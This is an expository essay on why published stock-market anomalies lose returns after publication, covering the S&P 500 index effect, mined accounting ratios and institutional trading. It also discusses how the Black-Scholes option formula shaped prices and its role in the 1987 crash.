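Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, measured the returns of 204 signals before and after trading costs. In the original samples, the average return was 0.68 percent a month before costs and 0.44 percent after costs. After publication, the average return after costs was 0.09 percent a month. This is close to the free-entry case above, in which traders keep arriving until the return just covers their costs. A published signal can therefore keep a sizable part of its return before costs and still earn a new investor almost nothing.

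*What Useful Alphas?* (2026) splits signals' returns by date and company size. The median signal earned about 0.48 percent a month through 2005 and about 0.19 percent afterward. In large stocks, it earned only about 0.07 percent after 2005, although 67 percent of the signals still had positive returns. Large stocks are generally the cheapest to trade, so we would expect arbitrage to leave the least profit there. Signals may also have been weaker in large stocks from the start. Because the paper uses the same cutoff date for every signal, these figures reflect everything that changed in markets around 2005 as well as publication.

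The results are worse still for an investor who relied on the old returns. *Out of Sample Alphas* (2025) covers 177 published signals with data from 1926 to 2023. Their average alpha fell after publication but remained highly significant, with a t-statistic of 9.43. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.) However, this alpha assumes an investor knows in hindsight how much to put into each signal. When the paper instead fixed the portfolio weights using data from before publication, the average alpha was indistinguishable from zero, with a t-statistic of 0.38.

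Some portfolio arithmetic suggests why this happens. Suppose an investor puts a stake *w* into a signal with alpha α and variance σ². If γ is the investor's aversion to risk, the benefit is

$$w\alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\sigma^2 w^2$$

The best stake is α/(γσ²), and at that stake the cost of the added risk is exactly half the expected gain. For example, the investor might expect to gain $6 and count the risk as a $3 cost. If the alpha then halves and the stake stays the same, the expected gain falls to $3 and the net benefit is zero. A decay of 58 percent would leave the investor slightly worse off than without the signal. An investor who expected that decay and staked half as much would still benefit slightly.

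### Joining the S&P 500

The S&P 500 index effect is the rise in a company's share price when a committee adds it to this index of large American firms. Funds that track the index have to buy the shares, whatever they cost. In 1986, two studies reported that prices rose by about 3 percent around the announcements of these additions. Other investors could then profit by buying the shares before the funds did and selling to them.

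In *The Disappearing Index Effect*, Greenwood and Sammon (2025) followed additions and deletions from 1980 to 2020. Their main measure compares a company's share price just before the announcement with its price one trading day after the change takes effect, and subtracts the index's own return over that period. For additions, they also measured the return from the day before the announcement to the day after it.

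| Period | Additions, full window | Additions, announcement only | Deletions, full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | 3.4% | −4.6% |
| 1990s | 7.4% | 4.9% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | 4.1% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | 1.0% | 1.0% | −0.6% |

Sources differ slightly on the last figure for additions. The abstract for Greenwood and Sammon gives 0.3 percent on Harvard's website but "less than 1%" in the version listed with the journal's publication details. A 2024 manuscript of the paper reports 1.0 percent in one calculation and 0.8 percent in another. It also reports that the return was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the difference matters little.

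The effect more than doubled in the decade after the 1986 studies, so knowing about it evidently wasn't enough to remove it while index funds were growing. The later decline is also surprising, because the funds kept growing. They bought almost none of a newly added company's shares in the early 1990s and more than 7 percent by 2020.

Greenwood and Sammon describe the price change as the funds' net purchases, as a percentage of the company's shares, multiplied by a number *M*. With a smaller *M*, the same purchase moves the price less. They estimate that *M* fell from 6.75 in the late 1990s to 0.37 in 2010–2020. The average net purchase in 2010–2020 was about 2.3 percent of a company's shares. At the earlier *M*, that would have raised the price by roughly 15 percent. The price actually rose by about 0.8 percent.

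Changes in the kinds of companies joining the index, such as their size and volatility, account for only a small part of the decline. It matters more that most additions now come from S&P's index of medium-sized companies. Funds that track the smaller index must sell these shares just as S&P 500 funds buy them, so the net purchase is only about 0.3 percent of the company. Returns for these companies fell from 6.7 percent in the late 1990s to −1.8 percent in the 2010s. Returns for companies that joined from outside S&P's smaller indexes fell less, from 10.2 to 5.4 percent. Tesla raised the second figure considerably, gaining 53 percent between the announcement that it would join and its addition in 2020.

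Investors may also have learned to buy before the announcement. In the 100 trading days beforehand, the companies' shares gained 9.6 percent in the 1990s and 18.7 percent in the 2010s. Early buying could explain the increase, but the committee could also have become more likely to choose companies whose shares had recently risen. In the last 20 days, when early buying seems most likely, the gain rose only from 1.5 to 2.4 percent. Greenwood and Sammon conclude that early buying played a limited role.

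They give more weight to other investors' growing readiness to sell to the funds. In 2020, index funds bought an average of 7.5 percent of each added company's shares, but total institutional ownership rose by only 0.65 percentage points. Sales by other institutions, probably hedge funds, pension funds and endowments, must therefore have offset most of these purchases. Banks and large index fund managers had also built specialized teams to handle these trades. Trading costs had fallen across the market too, but not by enough to explain the change, and much of that fall came earlier.

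This decline fits the free-entry example fairly well. As index funds grew, supplying shares to them became more profitable, which attracted more suppliers until little of the profit was left. Unlike the decay of most academic signals, this decline has little to do with data mining, because the effect persisted and even grew for years after researchers first reported it.

### Has the index effect returned?

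Jonathan Levin of Bloomberg, writing in Advisor Perspectives (2025), examined 172 additions to the S&P 500 since 2015. Share prices rose after the announcement by an average of 0.5 percent from 2015 to 2019 and 4 percent from 2020 onward. Lawes (2025) cites Goldman Sachs data showing that stocks added in 2025 beat an equal-weighted version of the index by an average of 7.4 percentage points on announcement day. The Motley Fool's *Reddit Joins the S&P 500 Tuesday* reports that Reddit's shares rose about 13 percent after S&P announced its addition in August 2026.

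Goldman's 7.4 points cover only announcement day, while Greenwood and Sammon's 7.4 percent for the 1990s continues until after the index funds have bought, so the match is a coincidence. Greenwood and Sammon's announcement-only figures, 4.9 percent in the 1990s and 1.0 percent in 2010–2020, are a better comparison, though they cover slightly more than announcement day. Levin's 4 percent is a substantial recovery from that 1.0 percent.

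The full effect may not have recovered, because returns around the announcement can differ widely from returns over the full window. In a 2022 version of Greenwood and Sammon, stocks added to the index in 2010 gained 2.0 percent around the announcement but were down 0.5 percent by the end of the full window. Stocks added in 2020 gained only 0.4 percent around the announcement but 5.5 percent over the full window, almost entirely because of Tesla.

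Levin and Goldman's analysts both attribute the larger jumps to individual investors, who have traded much more since the pandemic. The biggest winners, such as Palantir and Coinbase, were already popular with them. Fast-rising companies have also skipped the medium-sized index more often, so their additions bring no offsetting sales. Levin also suggests that once investors heard the jump was disappearing, they stopped trading on it and it faded further, until Tesla's rally persuaded a new group of traders that it was real.

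If this is right, belief in the jump has become partly self-fulfilling, because traders who expect the price to rise buy as soon as they hear the news. Their buying also leaves less profit for anyone who buys later. Goldman's analysts found no evidence that the new index members kept outperforming after the index change was complete.

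## Does publication cause the weakening?

The returns that McLean and Pontiff followed fell by 58 percent after publication, but that alone doesn't prove publication caused the fall. Investors may have read the papers and traded on them until the returns shrank. The returns may have been partly luck that didn't continue beyond the original sample. Trading may have become so cheap and fast that arbitrageurs removed mispricings of all kinds, including ones no journal had covered. Or the returns may have been a reward for bearing some risk, and either the risk or the reward later shrank.

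| Explanation | When returns should fall | Signals nobody published | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers trade on the paper | After publication, or a little earlier if drafts circulate | No fall | A fall wherever readers can trade cheaply |
| Luck | As soon as the original sample ends | The same fall, if someone picked them for their past returns | Weak returns throughout |
| Cheaper, faster trading | On the same calendar dates for every signal | The same fall | A fall when trading there becomes cheaper |
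| A change in risk | Whenever the risk changes | The same fall, if they carry the same risk | A fall only if the risk is shared |

### Which signals weakened most

In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) looked for the cause by comparing signals. They rebuilt 72 signals from American data for 1963 to 2014 and kept the 60 with an original Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. After publication, the Sharpe ratios of these signals fell by an average of 43 percent.

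They then measured traits of the signals that should matter if a given explanation is correct. Some traits, such as the size and liquidity of the companies a signal selects, affect how easily arbitrageurs could trade on it. Others are warning signs of *overfitting*, or tailoring a signal so closely to past data that it captures chance patterns. For example, they counted the operations in a signal's formula and recalculated its Sharpe ratio without the most influential 0.1 percent of observations.

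Publication year alone explained 30 percent of the variance in decay, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to the expected decay. Adding the overfitting measures raised the explained share to 45 percent, and adding the arbitrage measures raised it only to 47 percent.

Publication year fits both accounts, so this is weaker evidence against the publication account than it looks. Later researchers may have had to search harder for anything new, which leads to more lucky findings. Hedge funds also grew over the same decades and could react faster to each paper. On their own, the arbitrage measures explained 11 percent of the variance, so part of their effect overlaps with the other variables. They also measure how easily investors could have traded on a signal, not how much they did. Falck and colleagues conclude that both lucky findings and arbitrage contributed to the weakening.

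The timing somewhat favors the explanation that investors read the research and traded on it. Performance started to weaken about 18 months before publication, when drafts could already have been circulating. If the original results were due to luck, performance should have weakened much earlier, when the original samples ended. Falck and colleagues suspect, however, that the decline was too fast for arbitrage to explain.

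### Signals that nobody published

If readers cause the decline, signals that never appeared in a journal should weaken less. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested this with 29,315 ratios that a computer built from company accounts, without using theory to choose them. Each ratio divides one accounting item, or its change over a year, by another.

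For each of about 200 published signals, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic above 2 in the years the original researchers had used, which gave roughly 6,000 matches per signal. They scaled all the portfolios to earn 1 percent a month in those years and compared their later returns. In the paper's June 2024 version, the published signals kept 53 percent of their returns and the mined ratios kept 51 percent.

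Luck can't be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues also formed 3,160 portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols, for example by buying companies whose symbols start with A and shorting those whose symbols start with B. The portfolios with the best past records earned about zero afterward, so the accounting ratios evidently contained real information.

Mining could also have found several famous signals early. The strongest ratios from 1963 to 1980 concerned corporate investment, new shares and debt, and accruals (roughly, the part of profit that a company hasn't yet received in cash). Journals covered most of these themes years or decades later. On average, the returns from these ratios didn't decline from 1981 to 2004, but from 2005 to 2022 they were 40 percent as large as in the original years. Neither luck nor a quick reaction to each paper explains that pattern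 well.

Publication could still explain why the mined ratios weakened if they overlap with published signals. Funds that trade on a paper about corporate investment, for example, would also weaken dozens of similar ratios. Chen and colleagues checked this by dropping ratios whose returns had a correlation above 0.10 with the matched signal, and the results barely changed. In a broader check, they separated out ratios that resembled any signal already known when the sample ended. The remaining ratios did somewhat worse than published signals, although those with the strongest original records did about as well. But this check doesn't remove ratios resembling signals that journals published later, and those papers could have caused some of the decline.

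Hedge funds and other traders may also have found these ratios by mining the same accounts themselves, without reading about them in a journal. In that case, people still weakened the signals by acting on forecasts, but the forecasts were private.

The mined ratios and the published signals could also have weakened by similar amounts for different reasons. Suppose the mined ratios lost 30 percent of their return because that part had been luck, and 19 percent because trading became cheaper. Suppose the published signals lost 10 percent to luck, 19 percent to cheaper trading and 18 percent because readers traded on them. The mined ratios would keep 51 percent of their return and the published signals 53 percent, as in the actual data. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they matched signals more closely on past returns and t-statistics, which makes such a coincidence less likely but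 doesn't rule it out.

The two most famous signals give opposite results. The return on cheap stocks, ranked by accounting value relative to market price, fell from 0.96 to 0.62 percent a month after the original sample, while the return on the 171 mined ratios with similar records fell only from 0.83 to 0.69 percent. Momentum earned 0.66 percent a month after its original sample, compared with 0.48 percent for its 44 mined matches.

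Investment products show a similar decline without journal publication. Banks and asset managers sell rule-based strategies with simulated records of their past performance. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, studied 1,726 of these products from ten institutions. Their annual returns, adjusted to a common level of volatility, fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points once the products went live. The fall was over four points larger for products launched after the strongest runs in their type of strategy than for those launched after the weakest. The number of similar products launched around the same time, a rough measure of crowding, didn't predict the average fall. Sellers seem to have launched products when recent performance looked unusually good, much as a researcher might publish a signal after a lucky sample.

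### Cheaper and faster trading

American exchanges switched from quoting prices in fractions to cents in 2001, and computers took over much of the trading in the following years. Trading costs had already been falling. McLean and Pontiff cite a study of 12 signals whose returns declined after 1993. The study attributes the decline to lower trading costs and the growth of hedge funds.

McLean and Pontiff removed such general changes by comparing signals with one another in the same month. If cheaper trading lowers the returns of published and unpublished signals alike, it cancels out. Returns were still 0.179 percentage points a month lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.310 points lower after publication, declines of 31 and 53 percent. The difference between these declines, their measure of the publication effect, shrinks from 32 percentage points to about 23.

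Chen and colleagues got a different answer from data that run to 2022. They allowed every signal's return to shift after 2004 and estimated that this shift removed about 60 percent of the original return. After accounting for the shift, they found no further decline from the end of the sample or from publication for signals that the original papers didn't attribute to risk. The estimate is imprecise, though, and is also consistent with a further decline of up to about 28 percent. Half of McLean and Pontiff's signals had appeared in journals by 2001, so for many signals the years after 2004 are also the years after publication, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

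The newest replication, *What Useful Alphas?*, treats publication and cheaper trading as joint causes of the lower returns after 2005. The median return fell by about 73 percent in large stocks and 60 percent across all stocks, and arbitrage would predict the larger fall in large stocks. In large stocks after 2005, signals' returns differed barely more than they would by luck alone. The best signal earned 0.66 percent a month, or an estimated 0.06 percent after correcting for luck.

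Publication and cheaper trading may not have separate effects. Suppose a signal returns 0.58 percent a month and costs 0.60 percent to trade. A paper about the signal won't change its return, because nobody can profit from trading on it. If the cost then falls to 0.20 percent, readers of the paper will trade until the return falls to 0.20 percent too. The decline required both the paper and the lower cost, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

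Cheaper trading lowers a signal's return only if someone forecasts that the stocks are mispriced and trades on that forecast. So if lower costs explain most of the decline, people still caused it by acting on predictions, but academic papers mattered less.

### Rewards for risk

A reward for bearing a risk that investors already understand should survive publication. Chen and colleagues read the papers behind 199 signals and found that the papers attributed only 18 percent of the signals to risk and 59 percent to mispricing. The rest were left unexplained or undecided.

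The risk-based signals weakened by 71 percent, compared with 42 percent for the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. One risk-based signal favors companies that own a lot of real estate. Its author supported it with a detailed model of the economy in which such companies suffer more in bad times. After the original sample ended in 2005, the signal earned 0.01 percent a month through 2022.

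Investors who learned from a paper that some stocks were riskier than they had thought should have sold them. That would have lowered the stocks' prices and raised their later returns. Instead, returns fell. Chen and colleagues conclude that the papers either mistook mispricing for risk or identified risks that didn't last. The second possibility is consistent with the risk explanation, but it could account for most of the decay only if many different risks shrank after researchers wrote about them.

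### Returns in other countries

Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, followed 241 signals in 39 stock markets. The United States was the only country where returns reliably declined after publication. Jacobs and Müller believe barriers to arbitrage protect mispricings elsewhere. Short selling may be expensive or restricted, for example, so foreign readers of a paper can't easily trade on it. They also argue that the signals reflect mispricing more than data mining.

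The same result can also be evidence that publication isn't the cause. Investors everywhere can read the journals, so if papers were enough to cause the decline, it should have appeared in more than one country. Perhaps the decline came from something that changed more in the United States, such as the speed of trading.

Luck could also produce a decline only in the United States. Researchers mostly chose their signals because of high returns in American data, so luck inflated the American returns and made them likely to fall later. Nobody chose the signals for their foreign returns, so luck didn't inflate those or make them likely to fall. But luck can't explain why the signals worked abroad. A useful test would compare the levels of foreign and American returns. Luck probably played a small part if foreign returns are about as high as American returns were before publication, but it may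 have played a large part if they match the lower American returns from after publication.

Falck and colleagues made a version of this comparison for eight foreign markets from 2002 to 2018, and the result depended heavily on how they corrected for the number of stocks. Spreading a portfolio over more stocks reduces its random variation. If each stock's own risk is the only risk, the Sharpe ratio grows with the square root of the number of stocks, so a signal traded in 500 stocks would have about a third of the Sharpe ratio it has in 4,700. The average foreign ratio was 11 percent of the original American one with no correction, 41 percent with a simple correction, and 73 percent with one that allowed for risks the stocks share. For comparison, the American signals kept a little over half of their original ratio after publication.

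### Did investors trade on the papers?

Returns alone can't settle the question. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, makes this point with a simple model in which the return left for traders is

$$e = \frac{a}{N + 1}$$

where *a* is the size of the opportunity and *N* is the number of traders using it. If the number of traders rises from one to three, the return falls from *a*/2 to *a*/4. It falls by the same amount if there is still one trader and the opportunity halves. A chart of the returns would look identical in both cases. Changes in volatility, trading costs or the stocks in the sample can produce similar declines.

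Lee originally treated a signal's shortfall below its expected decay curve as a measure of crowding, but withdrew that interpretation in a revised version of the paper. In simulated returns with no traders, months with a negative average return over the past 36 months were about 1.6 times as likely as others to contain a crash, but only because the crash itself pulled down the average. The following month's crash risk was the same whether or not the average was negative. Lee concludes that a claim about crowding needs separate evidence, such as data on what investors hold.

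Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu (2019), in *When Anomalies Are Publicized Broadly, Do Institutions Trade Accordingly?*, used the holdings that large American institutions must report every quarter. For each of 14 well-known signals, they measured the change over nine months in institutions' ownership of the stocks the signal ranks highest, then subtracted the change for the stocks it ranks lowest. A positive difference means that institutions traded in line with the signal.

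| Period | All institutions | Hedge funds | Mutual funds | High-turnover institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| First four years after publication | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| All years after publication | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The numbers are percentage points of the companies' shares. For institutions as a whole, the increase from the original sample to the first four years after publication was statistically significant, and removing general trends made it larger, at 1.26 points. Hedge funds had already increased their trading before publication, which fits the early start of the decline in returns. The later drop in trading would make sense if most of the profit was gone by then.

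Calluzzo and colleagues also found that heavier trading on published signals tended to precede lower returns on them, but found no such relationship for signals not yet published. This is some of the best evidence that publication causes the weakening, although it covers only 14 prominent signals and doesn't rule out that something else caused both the trading and the lower returns.

Earlier studies had found that institutions ignored the signals or traded against them. McLean, Pontiff and Reilly, in *Taking Sides on Return Predictability*, call the evidence mixed. Part of the disagreement comes from grouping very different investors together. Guan (2021), in *Institutional Trading and Stock Anomalies*, found that institutions other than hedge funds tended to buy stocks that the signals classify as overpriced, while hedge funds didn't. Studies that average over many years before publication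 would also miss a change in behavior around the publication date.

Arbitrage should also change how a signal's two groups of stocks move together. When hedge funds have more money, they buy the stocks a signal favors and short the ones it ranks lowest, which pushes the two groups' prices in opposite directions. *Anomaly Discovery and Arbitrage Trading* reports that, across 99 signals, the correlation between the two groups' returns fell after discovery, and fell more when hedge funds' total wealth was more volatile. There is no reason to expect this pattern from luck, or from a general fall in trading costs unless arbitrageurs have also learned of the signal.

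### How much of the 58 percent belongs to publication?

In their main estimate, McLean and Pontiff attribute at least 32 of the 58 percentage points to publication. When they compare signals within the same month, the figure falls to about 23 points. Taken at face value, Chen and colleagues' comparison with mined ratios lowers it to zero, because published signals lost no more than unpublished ones.

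About 20 points seems a reasonable central guess for the effect of publication. Trading changes after publication, so an effect of zero is hard to believe, but the mined ratios suggest that 32 points is too high as a minimum. The true figure could still be above 30 if early readers of drafts caused much of the decline before publication. Trading on the signals by anyone, including funds that found them independently, probably accounts for a larger share of the decline than publication alone. The strongest mined ratios kept their full returns for more than two decades, then weakened when trading on them became cheap, which suggests that luck wasn't the main problem.

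A randomized trial could give a much firmer answer. Journals could accept papers on 200 new signals, publish 100 of them at random and hold back the rest for five years. Luck, trading costs and changes in risk would affect both groups equally on average, so any difference in returns would come from publication. McLean and Pontiff's figures imply that a typical signal's monthly return has a standard deviation of about 3 percent. With 100 signals in each group, the difference in average returns would then have a standard error of

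$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{60}} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{100}} \approx 0.05$$

percentage points a month, if the signals are close to independent. A publication effect of 32 percent would be about 0.19 points, which is large enough to detect.

The main difficulty would be keeping the signals secret. Authors would have to keep their drafts offline and turn down seminar invitations for five years. Even then, funds could find the withheld signals in public data, or weaken them by trading on similar published ones. Either would make the measured effect of publication too small.

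## When does wide use of a model make it truer, and when does it make it fail?

Trading signals tend to weaken once investors use them, but some financial models have become more accurate with use. The best-known example is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options. Option prices in Chicago moved closer to the formula during the 1970s, while traders there were learning to use it. In October 1987, investors who relied on the same mathematics sold into the Dow Jones index's worst one-day fall. Option prices have fitted the formula less well ever since.

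A *call option* is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the *strike price*, on or before a set date. A *put option* is the right to sell at the strike price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and a call lets its owner buy one for $100 in a month. The call will be worth $10 if the share ends the month at $110, and nothing if it ends at $90. It is harder to work out what the call should cost now.

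### How the formula prices an option

Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the son of the sociologist who wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies) answered this in 1973 by working out what it would cost to copy the option. Suppose the share can only end the month at $110 or $90, and borrowing is free. A trader borrows $45, adds $5 of her own and buys half a share for $50. If the share rises, her half is worth $55, and she has $10 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her half is worth $45, just enough to repay the loan. The option pays the same amounts, so it should also cost $5. If it sold for $7, anyone could sell the option, spend $5 on the copy and keep $2 without risk.

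The chance that the share will rise doesn't affect this price, but the size of the possible moves does. If the share could end at $120 or $80, the copy would cost $10.

Real prices move all the time, so the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares in the copy. Black, Scholes and Merton assumed that she can do this continuously and without cost, and that the share's returns follow a bell curve, which makes very large moves extremely rare. The price of a call is then

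$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here *S* is the share price, *K* the strike price, *r* the riskless interest rate, *T* the time left in years and σ the share's yearly volatility. *N*(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*. The copy should contain *N*(*d*₁) shares, a number traders call *delta*, which was one half in the example above. For a $100 share with a volatility of 30 percent, a one-month call with a $100 strike should cost about $3.45 if the interest rate is zero.

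Traders can look up every input except the volatility, so they can run the formula backward from an option's market price to find the volatility that would produce that price. This is the option's *implied volatility*. Since volatility is a property of the share, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility. If an option with a $95 strike has an implied volatility of 28 percent and one with a $105 strike has 34 percent, market prices don't fit the formula.

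### How traders brought prices into line

The model fit market prices poorly at first. Mathew Gladstein, a trader at an investment bank, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening of the Chicago Board Options Exchange on April 26, 1973. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that the first day's market prices were 30 to 40 percent above the formula's, and that Gladstein called Scholes in a panic to say the model was a joke. Scholes checked the numbers and persuaded him that the options were overpriced. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money so that he could sell them.

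Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders. The instructions explained how to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the one with the lower volatility and sell the other. Traders called this *spreading*. In the example above, a subscriber would buy the option at 28 percent and sell the one at 34 percent. Buying raises the lower volatility and selling reduces the higher one, so each trade brings the market a little closer to the formula.

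MacKenzie (2003) reports in *An Equation and its Worlds* that by the second half of the 1970s, the remaining differences were too small to matter economically. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein later ran the most thorough early tests, using the exchange's own records, and the formula broadly passed. These tests required some judgment. In one case, options on Polaroid traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein averaged such prices and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day.

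Market rules also moved toward the formula's assumptions. The formula assumes that investors can buy shares entirely on credit, but in 1973 the Federal Reserve's Regulation T prevented this. Regulators later allowed it for options dealers whose holdings stayed close to the formula's delta. The formula also helped options lose their reputation as gambling. One regulator had compared them to marijuana and thalidomide, but the exchange's lawyer recalled that the gambling issue went away once people could describe options trading as efficient pricing.

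MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, concluded from this history that the formula succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it described existing price patterns.

### Degrees of performativity

This conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, gives each of them a name.

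| Term | What has to be true | Example from options |
|---|---|---|
| Generic performativity | People in the market use the model | Traders bought Black's price sheets |
| Effective performativity | Using the model changes what happens | Regulators let dealers borrow more if they followed the formula |
| Barnesian performativity | Using the model makes the market more like it | Spreading evens out implied volatilities |
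| Counterperformativity | Using the model makes the market less like it | Sales based on the formula deepen a crash |

The third is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who studied beliefs that validate themselves. A researcher can establish generic performativity by watching traders at work. To establish the other three, the researcher must judge what would have happened without the model.

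MacKenzie doesn't think just any formula could have become true through wide use. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled every price. Buyers would have paid $6.90 for an option that costs $3.45 to copy, and kept losing money until they noticed. Other traders would have sold as many of these options as they could.

Kleitsikas and colleagues have since written down a mathematical version of convergence to a model. In their 2025 paper, the price *s* changes according to

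$$ds = \varepsilon\,(r - s)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where *r* is the valuation implied by the strategy that most dealers use, ε is the strength of its pull on the price, and the last term adds random moves. The expected gap between the price and a fixed valuation shrinks by a factor of *e*<sup>−ε*t*</sup> over a time *t*. If ε is 0.5 per day and the price starts $4 below the valuation, the expected gap is $2.43 after one day and $0.33 after five. Random moves keep knocking the price away, but in the long run they keep it within a typical distance of σ/√(2ε), so a stronger pull produces a closer fit.

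They also prove that a performatively stable strategy exists. Until dealers settle on that strategy, the pull makes prices partly predictable, and a dealer who knows about it can profit at the expense of those who don't.

However, the paper assumes the pull and doesn't derive it from anyone's trades. The equation would draw prices toward the doubled formula just as it would toward the correct one. If ε were −0.5 instead, the same $4 gap would grow to $6.59 in a day, and the model's users would drive the price away from their own valuation. The sign of ε therefore has to come from evidence about how users trade.

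### Was it the formula or the exchange?

Options existed long before the formula, so option markets from before and after it can be compared. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) compares quotes from a financial newspaper of 1873 to 1875, for options on 17 stocks, mostly railroads, with options on 20 heavily traded stocks from 2001 to 2004.

The patterns were much the same in both periods. Options on more volatile stocks had higher implied volatilities, the implied volatilities of different stocks tended to move together, and a stock's implied volatility rose when its price fell. Traders already knew the basic idea of copying an option by 1902, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that London dealers who sold a call would immediately buy half the shares, the same fraction as in the example above.

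The level of option prices did fall. For a stock with a volatility of 30 percent, Mixon estimates that implied volatility fell from 54 percent in the 1870s to 36 percent in the 2000s. A one-month call on a $100 share would have fallen in price from about $6.20 to $4.15, compared with $3.45 if implied volatility had matched the stock's actual volatility. A more cautious assumption about how strongly the stock's options followed the rest of the market lowers the 1870s estimate to 45 percent, or about $5.20.

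To find out when the change happened, Mixon followed McDonald's, one of the first 16 stocks with options on the Chicago exchange, from 1971 to 1990. Its implied volatility exceeded its recent actual volatility by an average of 16.2 percentage points before the exchange opened and 1.2 points afterward. Most of the fall came as soon as trading started there, so Mixon attributes it mostly to the exchange. In the old market, a handful of wealthy speculators sold options and most customers could only buy them, while on the exchange many professionals competed to buy and sell them.

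This evidence comes from a single stock, and its timing doesn't separate the two explanations very well, because the formula appeared in print the same year the exchange opened and Gladstein had the formula's prices on the first day. Mixon himself concludes that Barnesian performativity took place.

Mixon and MacKenzie also measure different things. The gap that closed in 1973 was between implied volatility and the stock's actual volatility. Competition among sellers can close that gap by making all options cheaper, without making their implied volatilities more alike. MacKenzie's main evidence is that the implied volatilities of different options came to match one another, which is what spreading would achieve. Mixon's results suggest that the formula deserves much less credit for making options cheaper, but they do less to weaken the claim that it brought implied volatilities into line.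 The match was never exact, though. During the 1970s and 1980s, options with low strikes sometimes had higher implied volatilities than those with high strikes, and sometimes lower ones.

Nicolas Brisset (2017) goes further in *On Performativity*, arguing that the formula never became self-fulfilling and that the crash of October 1987 proves the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. He is right about share prices. The theory implies that crashes practically never happen, and no amount of spreading between options could have made shares conform to it. MacKenzie agrees that its assumption about share prices never became more accurate. But traders can price options with a formula even if its assumptions about shares are false, and for about a decade before the crash, option prices roughly matched the formula's.

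Traders who used the formula probably made implied volatilities more uniform from the mid-1970s until 1987, although nobody has measured how much of the improvement they caused. The formula also changed how traders work. They still quote and compare options by implied volatility, even though the formula is no longer accurate.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

In 1976 the financial economist Hayne Leland saw another use for the formula's copying method. An investor who owns shares can insure them against a fall by buying puts, which give her the right to sell at the strike price. Puts are expensive, but Leland realized that she could copy them by trading. He helped set up a firm to sell this service, known as *portfolio insurance*, which attracted more and more large institutions as share prices boomed in the 1980s.

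Suppose a fund wants the payoff of one million shares, each insured for a year against falling below $100. With 20 percent volatility and zero interest, the formula gives the following holdings, with the rest of the fund's money in cash.

| Share price | Shares the fund should hold | Shares sold since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 540,000 | |
| $90 | 335,000 | 205,000 |
| $80 | 155,000 | 180,000 |

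(The table assumes that the price falls quickly, so nearly the whole year is left.) The fund sells as the price drops and buys as it recovers. A single fund can do this safely because its orders are small compared with everyone else's. When many funds do it, their sales push the price down, which requires them to sell more. Traders call this a *gamma trap*. Gamma is the rate at which delta changes as the share price moves, so it determines how much the funds have to trade.

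On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6 percent and the broader S&P 500 index fell about 20 percent. Futures on the S&P 500, contracts that let investors buy or sell the index in advance, fell 29 percent. Under the formula's assumptions, the chance of a fall that large was about 1 in 10<sup>160</sup>. Portfolio insurers used these futures more than any other instrument. MacKenzie and Bamford report that the futures trader at Leland's firm warned his bosses that prices would go to zero if he made all the sales the method required.

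A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady later found that portfolio insurers had sold about $2 billion of shares and $4 billion of futures that day. The futures sales were a large part of the day's futures trading, but the combined sales were only around 0.2 percent of the value of all American shares. The sales would have needed an enormous price impact to cause a 20 percent fall by themselves.

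Gérard Gennotte and Leland explained in 1990 how that could happen. Other investors couldn't tell that the insurers were selling because of a formula, so they might have taken the sales as a sign that someone had bad news and refused to buy even at much lower prices. But the economist Richard Roll pointed out that markets fell around the world that month, including in countries where few investors used portfolio insurance. MacKenzie and Bamford say it is hard to be certain how much the insurers contributed. The insurers probably made the American fall faster and deeper, but something else must have started it.

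The formula assumes that traders can adjust their holdings without moving the price and that prices don't suddenly collapse. Neither assumption held on the day of the crash. To the extent that the formula's users helped cause the crash, it was counterperformative, because their use of the formula helped make its assumptions false.

The effect on option prices lasted. Before the crash, implied volatility was roughly the same at every strike price. Since then, options that pay off in a crash have had higher implied volatilities than others, a pattern called the *volatility skew*. On a $100 share, for example, a put with an $80 strike might have an implied volatility of 30 percent, and one with a $100 strike 20 percent. Under the old instructions for spreading, a trader would sell the $80 put and buy the $100 put. After 1987, traders had good reason to hesitate, because whoever sells the $80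 put has to pay out in the next crash.

MacKenzie cites research showing that big falls happen more often than the bell curve predicts, but not often enough to explain the full size of the skew. He tentatively suggests that options traders are protecting themselves against another collapse of the whole system. Options on whole indexes began trading in 1983 and drew professional investors away from options on single stocks. Mixon suggests that this change in buyers may also help explain the skew in single-stock options.

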